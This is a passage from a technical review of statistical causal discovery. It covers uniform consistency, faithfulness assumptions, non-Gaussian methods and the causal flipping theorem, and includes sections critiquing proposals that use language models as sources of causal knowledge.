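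Another of Glymour's points is more effective against Robins and Wasserman. He says that an inquiry that found the causes of most of the variation in a social phenomenon, but missed the small causes, "would be a triumph". Robins and Wasserman assign a small prior to the hypothesis that there is no confounding at all. An analyst might consider that hypothesis absurd and still believe that any confounding is weak. If confounders could contribute at most 0.05 to the correlation between late app use and low mood, then a correlation near zero would mean that the effect is no larger than about 0.05 in standardised units. This fits Robins and Wasserman's conclusion that nobody can settle questions about small effects. But the 0.05 limit would have to come from outside the data.

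The two sides also disagree about what a statistical method should guarantee. Glymour (2009), in *Causation and Statistical Inference*, observes that some statisticians accept only uniformly consistent estimators, a requirement that sometimes rules out every possible estimator. Many Bayesians require only that the analysis converge on the truth for a set of possible truths with prior probability one. That standard permits failures near cancellation if the analyst considers them improbable enough.

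Members of both camps wrote the 2003 paper together and agreed that the choice of prior depends on subject-matter knowledge. This was a substantial concession to Robins and Wasserman. The algorithms can work without knowledge of particular causal arrows, but an analyst who trusts their conclusions needs some reason to think that strong hidden confounding is rare in the field.

### Bayesian software that leaves out confounders

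Many Bayesian discovery programs consider only graphs without hidden confounders, which amounts to giving "no confounding" a prior probability of one. In *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?*, Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova (2026) worked out what happens when that assumption is wrong. They studied linear models with normally distributed variables, in which one hidden variable affects exactly two of the measured ones and neither of those two directly affects the other.

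The program scores each graph by how well it fits, with a penalty for every additional arrow. Let ρ be the correlation that the hidden variable produces between the two measured variables, after adjusting for the measured causes of one of them. With N observations, adding a false arrow between them improves the score when

N log(1 / (1 − ρ²)) > log N.

For large samples, this means a correlation above roughly √(log N / N), which is about 0.21 for 100 observations, 0.083 for 1,000 and 0.030 for 10,000. As the sample grows, weaker confounding is therefore enough to make the program accept a false arrow.

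The false arrow can also change the program's confidence in other arrows. Suppose that a busy road causes street noise, that noise and evening coffee both break sleep, and that living in a city, which nobody recorded, increases both noise and coffee drinking. Ghosh and colleagues analyse a graph of this shape. The highest-scoring version adds an arrow from coffee to street noise, because the false arrow scores higher when it points at the variable that already has a measured cause. This false arrow makes noise a collider, which fixes the direction of the correct arrow from road to noise and raises that arrow's probability from one half to nearly one.

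Anyone who knows what the variables mean would delete the arrow from coffee to noise, but that would not fix the analysis, because an arrow from noise to coffee would then score best. The useful outside knowledge is that city living might affect both, and this program cannot represent a hidden common cause. A program that allows hidden common causes could use that knowledge, but it would reach fewer conclusions.

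### A language model as the source of outside knowledge

The necessary outside knowledge is not always available. Spirtes and colleagues point out that in fields such as gene expression, a dataset can have tens of thousands of variables, and researchers often know too little to narrow down the possible graphs. Expert knowledge can also be wrong. They re-examined a study of 72 countries in which two social scientists had concluded that foreign investment promotes dictatorship. The PC algorithm found graphs that fit the data and in which investment, if it had any effect, reduced dictatorship. Spirtes and colleagues do not think these graphs are well supported, but consider them at least as good as the original model.

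A language model is trained on far more of the literature than any expert has read, and researchers can query it about thousands of pairs of variables. Some researchers give a model only the variables' names and ask for the direction of each arrow in a causal graph, or for the whole graph. Others feed the model's answers to a causal discovery algorithm, either as prior probabilities or as constraints on the graphs it can search.

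A language model can supply background knowledge about causes even if it can't infer new causal relations from data, because it only has to repeat what is known. For example, a model that has merely memorised that coffee does not cause street noise can still be used to remove an incorrect arrow from coffee to street noise in a causal graph. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reviews studies in which models could retrieve known causal relations but failed to infer new ones from statistical evidence. One group of critics called language models "causal parrots".

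But an agent looking for discoveries is most interested in relations that are not yet known. In one of the studies that Roy and Parbhoo review, models did markedly worse on causal questions from news too recent to be in their training data. If nobody has established whether late app use lowers mood, the model can draw only on what people have written about it, and much of that may rest on correlations like the one the agent has just found. If some of that writing is based on the same survey, using the model's answer as a prior counts the same evidence twice.

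Models are also better at suggesting confounders than at ruling them out. A model asked what might affect both app use and mood can list chronic pain, night shifts, loneliness and dozens of other possibilities, any of which may be worth measuring. But Robins and Wasserman's argument depends on how probable it is that no important confounder has been missed. Published papers rarely establish that, so a model has little to learn it from. Its knowledge will therefore give an agent reasons to withhold a causal conclusion more often than reasons to draw one.

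### Letting agents assist but not conclude

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, by Spirtes and his co-authors, proposes keeping language models out of the inference altogether. Agents would supply no arrows, directions, priors, constraints or causal conclusions. They could inspect the data, look up background material, explain what each algorithm assumes and help people read the resulting graph.

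On this argument, readers must be able to tell where each arrow in a causal diagram came from. If a language model helped choose the arrows, any of them might reflect the data, a common belief in the training text, the wording of the prompt or a mechanism the model made up.

The paper describes an online platform, causal-learn+, that follows this principle. An agent summarises the uploaded data and suggests how to handle problems such as missing values, but changes nothing until the user accepts. The agent then explains the available algorithms, and the user chooses one. Conventional code runs the independence tests and draws the graph without any language model. The platform stores the agent's suggestions, the user's choices and the algorithm's output separately, so users can trace or undo each step.

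The paper's example uses 50 questionnaire items about personality, answered by nearly 20,000 people. The algorithm groups related answers under hidden variables. The agent may note that one group resembles conscientiousness, but it should not label the hidden variable as that trait or adjust a threshold until the expected five traits appear.

These rules make an analysis easier to audit. The paper does not compare the accuracy of graphs made with and without a model's knowledge, so it gives no evidence that a model's arrows are worse than an algorithm's. The rules also depend heavily on the user, because a constraint can enter the analysis once a user or a domain expert approves it. A beginner who finds the agent's explanation convincing may approve whatever it suggests, and a research agent that works with little human direction may have nobody to ask for approval.

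Robins and Wasserman doubt the algorithm's conclusions even when no language model has interfered, so keeping the model away from the algorithm does not answer their objection either. They would want more outside knowledge in the analysis, as long as it was sound. An agent could partly satisfy both camps by citing evidence, such as a randomised trial, for each causal arrow it proposes. Readers could then check the trial instead of trusting the model's memory of it.

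### A proof that language models fail, and a proposed escape

Roy and Parbhoo offer a different reason for not letting the model make the final decision. They claim to prove that the usual ways of training and prompting language models cannot distinguish between causal graphs that produce similar observations, and they propose a procedure that avoids the problem.

Corr2Cause is a benchmark of written puzzles. Each puzzle lists the correlations and independences among variables with names like A, B and C, then states a causal hypothesis. The correct answer is "yes" only if the hypothesis holds in every causal graph that fits the list. When asked directly, GPT-4 had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 29.1 out of 100. A much smaller model, LLaMA-7B, scored 92.0 after training on about 200,000 similar puzzles.

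The proof concerns kernel predictors. Such a predictor turns each text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and computes a score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Training changes the weights but not the representations. Take two candidate answers to one puzzle, and let s⁺ and s⁻ be their scores. If the similarity of their representations is at least 1 − δ, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction, then

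|s⁺ − s⁻| ≤ Bκ√(2δ),

where B limits the size of the weights and κ the length of the representations. The reasoning is that a weighted sum cannot change by more than the size of the weights times the distance between the two representations, and that distance is at most κ√(2δ). This last step also requires the two representations to have the same length, a condition that Roy and Parbhoo do not state.

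The description of a puzzle with d variables grows in length roughly as d², while the part that distinguishes two answers stays short. Roy and Parbhoo therefore assume that δ shrinks as 1/d², so the largest possible gap between the scores shrinks as 1/d. Going from 6 variables to 24 would cut that gap to a quarter.

The bound applies to real models only to the extent that they behave like kernel predictors. A neural network does so in what theorists call the lazy regime, where training barely changes its internal representations. Networks can also learn new representations, and the bound does not cover those that do. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that leaving the lazy regime might remove the obstacle. An agent can avoid the bound more simply by passing the listed independences to an ordinary program that works out which graphs fit them.

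The bound also has little to do with the 2003 theorem, even though both concern graphs that look alike. Corr2Cause states every independence exactly, so there is no sampling error. The difficulty is reasoning from a long text, which a better reasoner could overcome, but better reasoning cannot overcome the limit that the 2003 theorem establishes.

Roy and Parbhoo's alternative is Agentic Causal Bayesian Optimization, or A-CBO. It works as follows:

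1. A language model reads the puzzle and proposes eight candidate graphs, which start with equal probability.
2. A program finds the most informative question of the form "Does C change if somebody sets A?", meaning the one on which the candidates disagree most usefully.
3. The language model answers the question three times, and the majority answer counts.
4. The program multiplies the probability of each candidate by 0.9 if it agrees with the answer and by 0.1 if it does not, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.
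5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until one candidate dominates, for at most 20 rounds.

Roy and Parbhoo call the language model an "interventional oracle", although nobody sets A or measures C. They explain in an appendix that the model's answers replace the physical experiment, and they consider this legitimate if the model is right more than half the time.

Roy and Parbhoo's leading example, which their method is supposed to solve, shows why the assumption behind the method often fails. They compare the chain A → B → C with the fork A ← B → C. A real intervention would tell the two apart, because setting A changes C in the chain but not in the fork. The graphs are Markov equivalent, although Roy and Parbhoo state that they are not, and the model receives the same puzzle text and the same question whichever graph is true. If it answers "yes" with probability p, it is right with probability p for the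 chain and 1 − p for the fork, so it cannot be right more than half the time for both.

The supporting lemma does not help, because it concerns how easily a kernel can separate the answers "yes" and "no", not whether the model will choose the right one.

The convergence theorem has a separate problem: its proof wrongly assumes that every question separates the true graph from all its rivals at once. For n candidates and an error rate η, the theorem guarantees that A-CBO will find the true graph within T rounds with probability at least 1 − nη^T, where T is log n / log((1 − η)/η), rounded up. With the settings in the experiments, n = 8 and η = 0.1, this gives one round and a probability of at least 20%. Lowering η to 0.01 still gives one round but raises the guaranteed probability to at least 92%. But with eight candidates and one yes-or-no answer, even if the answer were always right, the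 best possible guess would be correct only a quarter of the time on average.

The update rule also treats each answer as independent evidence. If two candidate graphs start out equally likely, one answer moves the odds to 9 to 1, and three answers that agree move them to 729 to 1. But a model with a mistaken belief may repeat the mistake in every answer that depends on it, and the program would then become nearly certain of the wrong graph just as quickly.

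### What the A-CBO experiments measured

On the original puzzles, A-CBO raised the F1 score of GLM-5.1 from 34.2 to 93.2 and that of an untrained LLaMA-7B from 26.8 to 72.6. Every puzzle contains the information needed to answer it, so the scores most likely rose because dividing a long deduction into short questions helps the model reason. A-CBO can also call the model up to 60 times per puzzle after the first step. Roy and Parbhoo compare it with single direct answers and with trained models, but not with the same model given 60 calls of another kind or a program for checking graphs.

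Their larger benchmark, with 7 to 24 variables, is harder to interpret because, according to its description, the correct answer to every test puzzle is "no". If so, always answering "no" would score 100%, and the results would measure only how readily each method rejects a hypothesis. A-CBO with GLM-5.1 averaged 83% or 86% accuracy, depending on the table, compared with 52% and 58% for two versions of a smaller trained model.

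A table in the same paper gives a different share of positive answers, between 16% and 46% depending on the number of variables. If the test puzzles have that mix, always answering "no" would score about 63% on average, which is still better than both trained models. Whichever figures are right, the baselines are too weak to show that A-CBO has an advantage in causal reasoning.

The model would have more information to use with real variables than it does with letters. If asked whether stopping a person from using apps at night would change their mood, it could draw on what its training data contained about sleep and depression. A-CBO would then use a language model as a source of priors, with an assumed error rate of 10% that nobody had measured for that question. Roy and Parbhoo say that the model only supports the decision, because a separate program updates the probabilities. Yet once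 the candidates are listed, only the model's answers make one more probable than another. If the literature does not settle whether app use affects mood, asking the model again adds nothing, and somebody would have to change people's app use and measure their mood.

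## The view that stronger assumptions restore the guarantee

The rival graphs behind the 2003 theorem only barely satisfy faithfulness. In the four-variable example, the graph in which low mood breaks sleep has a partial correlation of 0.0012 where the original graph has exactly zero. Zhang and Spirtes proposed two stronger versions of faithfulness, either of which makes uniform guarantees possible. They assumed linear models in which every variable is normal with variance 1. In these models, an arrow of strength 0.5 means that setting the cause one standard deviation higher raises the effect by half a standard deviation.

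### A minimum size for correlations

Their more direct proposal is λ-strong-faithfulness. Take any two variables a and b, and any set C of other variables to hold fixed. The assumption is that

some path between a and b is unblocked given C ⟺ |ρ(a, b | C)| > λ,

where ρ is the partial correlation and λ is a small number fixed in advance. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary faithfulness. In the smoking example, where the correlation is 0.72 + 0.9c, a λ of 0.01 excludes every c between about −0.811 and −0.789. That range contains all the troublesome cases in the earlier table.

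Zhang and Spirtes proved that the usual algorithms, unchanged, are uniformly consistent under this assumption. More exactly, for any Markov equivalence class there is a test of whether the true graph belongs to it. The test always gives a definite answer, and its worst-case chance of error tends to zero as the sample grows. It checks whether each correlation and partial correlation among the variables is zero, and four variables have 24 of these. If noise and coffee both cause broken sleep, and broken sleep lowers mood, then 5 of the 24 are zero and the other 19 exceed λ in absolute value. For any graph outside the class, at least one of the 24 changes from zero to more than λ, or the reverse. Wrongly accepting the class therefore requires an error in at least one of the individual tests, and the analyst can control their error rates.

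The proof holds even when the data omit some common causes, so the guarantee extends to FCI, a variant of PC that allows for hidden confounders. Strong faithfulness lets the analyst safely answer "no effect" when the correlation is close enough to zero, but it does not make any more questions answerable. A clear correlation between late app use and low mood could still come from a confounder.

The assumption also excludes much more than near-cancellation. Every arrow must be stronger than λ, and even that may not be enough. If the three arrows in the four-variable graph each have strength 0.2, noise and coffee have a partial correlation of only −0.0016 among people with the same mood, although nothing cancels. With λ at 0.01, three equal arrows would each need a strength of about 0.32 to satisfy the assumption.

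Zhang and Spirtes defend the strong faithfulness assumption by extending the usual argument for faithfulness, that exact cancellation has zero prior probability. For a given graph, any Bayesian who accepts that argument because of a smooth prior can also bring the prior probability of violating strong faithfulness below any chosen level, such as 1%, by making λ small enough. But this defence sets no lower limit on λ, so the value required might be 0.0001.

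### The price in data

The required sample size grows as 1/λ². An estimated correlation near zero behaves like the sample average in the earlier example of a normal mean, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For the same error rates of 5% and 10%, λ must be at least (1.96 + 1.28)/√n, so distinguishing a correlation of 0.01 from zero takes 324², or about 105,000, observations.

That is for one test. Keeping the total chance of any error among the 24 tests below 10% takes about three times as many:

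| λ | One test (errors of 5% and 10%) | All 24 tests (10% in total) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,050 | 3,000 |
| 0.05 | 4,200 | 12,000 |
| 0.01 | 105,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.001 | 10.5 million | 30 million |

Adding variables increases the required sample size fairly little by comparison. Ten variables have 11,520 correlations and partial correlations, but testing them all at a λ of 0.01 would take roughly 770,000 observations. For a single test, an analyst could use a λ of about 0.037 with the 7,497 people in the CoDaS study, but would need a λ of about 0.145 with its 497 students, which amounts to assuming that the graph produces no weak correlations.

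### Small correlation, small effect

Zhang and Spirtes's other proposal, the k-Constraint, allows weak arrows. It requires that

|ρ(a, b | C)| ≥ k × |strength of the arrow between a and b|

for every pair of variables and every set C, where k is a small positive constant. Ordinary faithfulness implies that a partial correlation of zero means no direct effect. The k-Constraint adds that a small partial correlation means a small direct effect. Suppose late app use raises mood directly by 0.3 and lowers it by 0.29 through lost sleep, leaving a correlation of 0.01. With k at 0.1, the constraint excludes this case, because a direct effect of 0.3 requires a correlation of at least 0.03.

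The guarantee is also weaker. Suppose an agent knows that the true graph is either the original four-variable graph or the rival in which low mood disrupts sleep. Under the k-Constraint, these two graphs never produce the same distribution. But Zhang and Spirtes proved that a uniformly consistent test of a particular non-zero effect must still sometimes return "no conclusion", even when the effect of sleep on mood is strong.

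This is because the direction of the sleep–mood arrow must be inferred from the arrows from noise and coffee, which may be very weak. Suppose k = 0.1 and the sleep–mood correlation is 0.5. If noise and coffee each affect sleep with strength 0.5, a rival model that matches their correlations with sleep must leave noise and mood with a partial correlation of at least 0.023 given sleep. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 14,500 observations. If noise and coffee each affect sleep with strength 0.02, the partial correlation can be as small as 0.0009, and the required sample rises to about 9 million. The required sample keeps growing as the arrows get weaker.

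Zhang and Spirtes therefore modify the algorithm to check those arrows first. The analyst chooses minimum values for the noise–sleep and coffee–sleep correlations. If either correlation appears from the data to be below its minimum, the algorithm returns "no conclusion" about the effect of sleep on mood. Zhang and Spirtes acknowledge that this builds some strong faithfulness into the procedure. But a weak arrow now leaves the analyst without an answer, whereas under strong faithfulness it would make the assumption false and could lead to a wrong answer.

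Unlike strong faithfulness, the k-Constraint generally needs data that include every common cause. It limits only the arrows between measured variables, so a hidden common cause can still cancel out the effect of one on another. Zhang and Spirtes report that if noise and mood might share a hidden cause, no non-trivial uniformly consistent test exists in the four-variable case.

One defence of the k-Constraint is based on ordinary practice. Social scientists often interpret regression coefficients causally and drop variables whose coefficients are not statistically significant. On a charitable reading, they already assume that a small correlation means a small effect.

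Anyone who drops variables in this way can hardly call the k-Constraint exotic, but that is not evidence that the constraint is true. With 10,000 observations and c = −0.79, an analyst of the smoking example would find an insignificant correlation of 0.009 and drop cigarettes from the model, even though their effect is 0.72. The constraint also does not justify dropping variables in small studies. With 200 people, a correlation of 0.13 is not significant at the 5% level, but with k at 0.1 it is compatible with a direct effect of any plausible size.

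### Restricting only triangles

Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, weakened the requirement further, because strong faithfulness is probably false in many fields. Their new assumption concerns only triangles, meaning three variables with an arrow between each pair. Let X, Y and Z form a triangle. Then

|ρ(X, Z | W)| ≥ k × |strength of the arrow between X and Z|

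must hold for every set W that leaves out Y, if Y is not a collider between X and Z. If Y is a collider, it must hold for every W that includes Y. In both cases, the path through Y is open and could cancel the direct arrow.

The assumption sets no minimum strength for arrows or size for correlations, and it even permits exact cancellation outside triangles. Suppose app use affects mood only through sleep and social contact. Each unit of app use reduces sleep by 0.6 units and increases contact by 0.6 units, and each unit of sleep or contact raises mood by 0.5 units. The two paths contribute −0.3 and +0.3, so app use and mood are uncorrelated, which violates ordinary faithfulness.

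The PC algorithm would infer contradictory arrows between mood and sleep here. It would find app use and mood independent with nothing held fixed, and infer that sleep is a collider between them, with an arrow from mood to sleep. It would also infer an arrow from sleep to mood, because it would find sleep and contact independent given app use.

Spirtes and Zhang's algorithm, Very Conservative SGS, checks every set of variables that might separate a pair. It would find that app use and mood are also independent when both sleep and contact are held fixed. The two findings conflict over whether sleep is a collider, so the algorithm marks that triple as ambiguous. It can still infer that sleep and contact both affect mood, and regressing mood on the two then estimates each effect as 0.5.

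The uniform guarantee covers the arrows and directions that the algorithm reports and the effect sizes it estimates, but it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find every arrow. If the algorithm misses an arrow in a triangle because a correlation looked like zero, the assumption ensures that the missing effect is small. For example, if k is 0.1 and the correlation is below 0.01, the effect is below 0.1. As the sample grows, the largest effect that the algorithm is likely to miss shrinks towards zero. To detect strong arrows missing elsewhere, the algorithm separately checks whether the finished graph implies independences that the data contradict. If it does, the algorithm returns "Unknown" for every effect.

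Spirtes and Zhang assume that the data include every common cause, that the number of variables is fixed and that no variable is almost determined by the others. Their algorithm is slow because the number of sets to check roughly doubles with each additional variable. Tests that control for many variables also have less power. They say it is unclear whether the new assumption is much more likely to be true, or whether the full algorithm is more accurate in practice. An earlier, simpler version, which marks ambiguous triples but otherwise works like PC, was more accurate than PC.

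### Nonlinear effects and feedback

Wang (2023), in *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning*, extended k-triangle-faithfulness to nonlinear and discrete data. Linear coefficients are no longer available to measure the strength of an arrow, so Wang defines it as the largest change in the effect's distribution that changing the cause can produce while the other direct causes stay fixed. The rest of the assumption keeps the same form, and the same kind of algorithm remains uniformly consistent.

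The extension needs two further conditions. No value of a variable must be too improbable given the others, and a small change in the variables held fixed must change the distribution of another variable only slightly. The second condition, smoothness, sets a maximum rate of change, which excludes confounders with abrupt effects like the one in Aronow and colleagues' simulation.

Dropping the linearity assumption means that estimation requires much more data. For an outcome with d direct causes, Wang's bound on the estimation error shrinks as (log n / n)^(1/(3+d)). With three direct causes, halving the bound takes roughly 64 times as much data, compared with about four times for a linear regression.

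A graph without loops cannot represent feedback, such as low mood disrupting sleep while poor sleep lowers mood. Zhang and Spirtes note that their 2003 results still hold for algorithms that allow loops, if there are no hidden confounders. Wang's thesis also addresses feedback, but uses other patterns in the data, such as constraints on the correlations among several measurements of the same hidden variables.

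Even when the analyst knows that a feedback loop exists, ordinary regression misestimates the effect. Suppose a one-unit increase in either sleep problems or mood problems raises the other by 0.5 units, with independent noise of equal variance. Regressing mood problems on sleep problems gives a coefficient of 0.8. But raising sleep problems by one unit from outside would raise mood problems by only 0.5 units, because the intervention stops mood problems from affecting sleep problems.

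### Using the shape of the noise

The assumptions so far make correlations and independences more informative. Restricting the form of the causal mechanisms can make other features of the data informative too. The best-known example is LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, which Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006. It assumes linear effects and independent noise that does not follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Under these assumptions, and if there are no hidden confounders, the data determine the whole graph, even for two variables.

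Suppose sleep problems X are equally likely to be −1 or 1, and so are all other influences on mood, E. Low mood is Y = X + E. The four combinations are equally likely:

| X | E | Y | Left over after predicting Y from X (Y − X) | Left over after predicting X from Y (X − Y/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the causal direction, the remainder is E, which is independent of X. In the reverse direction, the remainder is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it: it is always 0 when Y is −2 or 2, and never 0 when Y is 0. An analyst who checks both directions can therefore tell which variable is the cause. If X and E were normal, the remainder would be independent in both directions, and the analyst could not tell.

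*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) reviews several methods that exploit such asymmetries. When an effect is a nonlinear function of its cause plus independent noise, the prediction error is usually independent of the predictor only if the predictor is the cause. In a linear model with normal noise, assuming that every variable has the same noise variance also identifies the graph. The variable with the smallest variance then has no causes in the graph, so the analyst can place it first, remove its contribution to the others and repeat. However, whether the noise variances are equal depends on the units. Recording sleep in minutes instead of hours multiplies its variance by 3,600 and can reverse the inferred direction.

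These methods also have the uniformity problem, because noise can be arbitrarily close to normal, just as effects can be arbitrarily close to cancelling. Ni lists inference near such boundaries first among the field's open problems. If the noise differed from a normal distribution only by a skewness of 0.01, detecting the skewness would take about 470,000 observations, even for someone who could measure the noise directly. A uniform guarantee therefore requires assuming that the noise differs from normal by some minimum amount, which plays the same role as λ.

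Some recent methods report the remaining uncertainty instead of choosing one graph. One that Ni describes keeps every causal order that the data do not reject, calculates an interval for the effect under each, and combines the intervals. It also includes zero if any remaining order puts the outcome before the suspected cause. The result might be "either zero or between 0.3 and 0.5", which a single interval around the best estimate would not show. The method's coverage guarantee is itself only pointwise.

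### Non-normal data with hidden causes

Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen showed in *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models* that when there are hidden confounders, LiNGAM can still narrow the possible models to a finite number, though no longer to a single one. They also had to assume that effects along different paths do not cancel exactly, which LiNGAM without hidden variables does not require.

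In *Causal Discovery of Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Unobserved Confounding*, Schkoda, Robeva and Drton (2024) explain that, apart from exceptional cases, the distribution of the data determines the causal order and the number of hidden common causes, but not always the size of the effects. When one measured variable affects another and the two share ℓ hidden common causes, ℓ + 1 effect sizes fit the data equally well. Their algorithm finds these candidates without being given the number of hidden causes. It uses averages of products of three or more variables, which contain information that correlations don't.

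In the smoking example with c = −0.79, if the variables are normal, the data contain only the correlation of 0.009, which fits effects of either sign. If the variables are not normal, an agent can also infer from the data that two independent sources of variation affect both smoking and disease. One source raises disease by 0.72 for each unit it adds to smoking, and the other lowers it by about 0.16. One is the hidden cause and the other is the remaining variation in smoking, but the agent cannot tell from the data which is which.

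So the effect of smoking is either 0.72 or −0.16. If it is 0.72, the hidden cause makes smoking more likely and disease less likely. If it is −0.16, the hidden cause makes both more likely, and smoking slightly protects against disease. An agent would have to use outside knowledge to choose. If it reasoned that a cause of smoking is unlikely to protect people from disease, it would choose −0.16, which is wrong in this example.

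## The view that conclusions may be drawn if they can be withdrawn

An agent with no grounds for a stronger assumption could still draw a causal conclusion and withdraw it if later data count against it. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2010) defend this policy in *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification*. They accept that no method can be reliable at a given sample size. They also prove that, as the sample grows, any pointwise consistent method can repeatedly reverse the direction of a causal arrow, each time with a probability near one. They argue that because such reversals are unavoidable, the best method is one that converges to the truth with as few of them as possible.

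Experiments do not have this problem, because if a large randomised trial finds no correlation, any effect it missed is probably small. With observational data, the inferred direction of causation can reverse no matter how strong the effect is.

### How more data can force a reversal

The simplest case involves no causes. Suppose a pointwise consistent method tests whether the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 is exactly zero. If the mean is zero, the method must return "zero" with high probability at some sample size. A mean very close to zero produces almost the same samples at that size, so the method is likely to return "zero" for that mean too. But consistency requires it to switch to "not zero" at some larger size.

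For example, take a mean of 0.01 and a method that returns "zero" when the sample average is within √(log n / n) of zero. With 1,000 observations it returns "zero" about 99% of the time, and with a million it almost never does. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson call such a drop a retraction in chance. Let pₙ(T) be the probability that the method returns answer T given n observations. Its total retractions are

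Σₙ Σ_T max(0, pₙ₋₁(T) − pₙ(T)),

which adds up every fall in the probability of every answer. The method above makes about one retraction. If the probability of some answer briefly rose by a third and fell back, that would add two-thirds: a third while the other answers lost probability, and a third while this one did.

A mean can force only one such change, from "zero" to "not zero". Causal graphs can form longer chains, in which each graph's data can be almost indistinguishable from the previous graph's. The four-variable example gives a chain with one reversal. The construction starts from the rival graph used for Theorem 5, in which low mood breaks sleep and sleep has no effect on mood. Noise and coffee each affect sleep with strength 0.44, slightly more than the 3/7 that would match the original graph exactly. A fifth variable, bedroom temperature, is added and affects only sleep, with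 strength 0.01.

Suppose this modified rival is the truth. An agent runs the PC algorithm and treats any correlation below √(log n / n) as zero:

| | 1,000 observations | 1 million observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for correlations | 0.083 | 0.0037 |
| Noise and mood, given sleep (true size 0.012) | Treated as zero | Detected |
| Temperature and sleep (true size 0.01) | Treated as zero | Detected |
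| Temperature and mood (truly zero) | Treated as zero | Treated as zero |
| Usual conclusion | Broken sleep lowers mood | Low mood breaks sleep |

With 1,000 observations, the agent reaches the first conclusion more than 90% of the time and would estimate the effect at about 0.5. With a million, it reaches the second more than 99% of the time. It can distinguish between the two because bedroom temperature correlates with sleep but not with mood. If broken sleep lowered mood, a hot bedroom would lower mood too.

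### The causal flipping theorem

In their proof, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson build such chains for any consistent method. Suppose the method has concluded that X causes Y, while some variables are not yet connected to any others.

1. Choose a sample size at which the method returns X → Y with a probability near one.
2. Add arrows until every pair of connected variables has one. These variables then have no independences left to fix any direction, so the arrow between X and Y can point either way without changing which distributions the graph allows.
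3. Point it from Y to X, and add an arrow to X from an unconnected variable Z. Since Z and Y are independent, X is a collider, and only Y → X fits.
4. Choose arrow strengths that make the data from the new graph almost indistinguishable from the old data at the first sample size. The method still returns X → Y there, but consistency forces it to return Y → X at some larger size.
5. Repeat with another unconnected variable, choosing strengths close enough to the previous ones to leave the earlier answers in place.

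In the sleep example, the sixth variable might be the local football team's results. If these correlated with mood but not with sleep, mood could not be affecting sleep, and the inferred direction of causation would reverse again.

The theorem concerns a question with four possible answers: X → Y, Y → X, an arrow whose direction the independences do not determine, or no arrow. For any pointwise consistent method of answering this question, any distribution whose graph has at least k unconnected variables, and any ε > 0, there are distributions arbitrarily close to the original for which the method's total retractions exceed k − ε.

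The theorem covers linear models with normal noise and models in which every variable has finitely many values. It relies on the fact that a graph with fewer independences can always produce data that look like data from a graph with more. The limit of k matters little, because researchers can always measure another variable that has so far shown no correlation with the rest.

Letting the method return "no conclusion" would not prevent the reversals. A consistent method must eventually draw a conclusion, and the proof applies once it does.

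### Four algorithms on simulated data

To show that published algorithms behave this way, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson simulated a linear model with normal noise in which X causes Y. They fixed the strength of every arrow and ran four algorithms 100 times at each of several sample sizes. The algorithms were PC; FCI; CPC, the cautious version of PC that marks ambiguous triples; and GES, which searches for the graph with the best score.

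As the sample grew, the algorithms' answers moved from the true direction to the false one and back. GES stopped returning the true direction but tended not to return the false one. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson therefore changed three arrow strengths slightly for GES, and its answers then reversed fully. In that version, the arrow between X and Y had a strength of 0.5, and two other arrows had strengths of about 0.025 and 0.005. Detecting a correlation of 0.005 with 80% power takes about 314,000 observations.

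CPC and GES made about two full retractions, the minimum for this chain of graphs. PC and FCI made an extra partial one, because their chance of returning X → Y rose and then fell around 10,000 observations. PC tests whether X is independent of another variable, Z3, given one further variable at a time. At that sample size, the tests missed the dependence about a third of the time. When they did, PC inferred that Y was a collider between X and Z3, and so pointed the arrow from X to Y. An equally simple graph with the opposite arrow also fitted the data. CPC avoided the spike because it cross-checks the inference against other tests.

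However, the true direction was X → Y, so the spike temporarily made PC right more often. Counting retractions penalises an algorithm for giving a correct answer that it later withdraws. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare methods across all possible truths, but fewer retractions do not necessarily mean fewer errors at a particular sample size.

### Why fewer retractions favour simpler graphs

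A preference for graphs with fewer arrows usually rests on the belief that the world is simple, or on a prior that amounts to the same thing. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson justify the preference without either. They cite the Ockham efficiency theorem, according to which the methods that minimise retractions are exactly those that systematically prefer simpler models.

Suppose an agent adds a direct arrow from street noise to mood before detecting any dependence that requires one. The dependence may never appear, however much data the agent collects, and a consistent method must then delete the arrow. Weak effects elsewhere could still force the agent to make all the later reversals that any consistent method faces, so adding the arrow early leads to one more retraction than necessary. An agent that waits for the dependence avoids the extra retraction. For the same reason, it should wait when two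 equally simple graphs fit the data, which PC failed to do.

This argument compares worst cases and supports a rule about which conclusion to try first. It gives no reason to think that the simpler graph is more likely to be true, and in the sleep example the simpler graph is false.

### Standards between pointwise and uniform

Pointwise consistency permits any number of reversals, and uniform consistency cannot be achieved. Later work looks for achievable standards between the two. In 2020, Konstantin Genin and Conor Mayo-Wilson introduced one called statistical decidability. A question is statistically decidable if, for every α > 0, some pointwise consistent method gives a wrong answer ("no conclusion" does not count as wrong) with probability at most α at every sample size, whatever the truth. A weaker standard, progressiveness, requires only that more data never reduce the chance of the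 correct answer by more than α.

| Standard | Chance of a wrong answer | When the correct answer becomes likely |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform consistency | Low once the sample reaches a known size | At a known sample size |
| Statistical decidability | Low at every sample size | Eventually, at an unknown size |
| Progressiveness | May be high, but the chance of the correct answer never falls much | Eventually, at an unknown size |
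| Pointwise consistency | May be high, and may rise after falling | Eventually, at an unknown size |

Statistical decidability rules out flipping, because a flip requires a high chance of the wrong direction at some sample size. The flipping theorem therefore implies that the direction of an arrow is not statistically decidable in linear models with normal noise.

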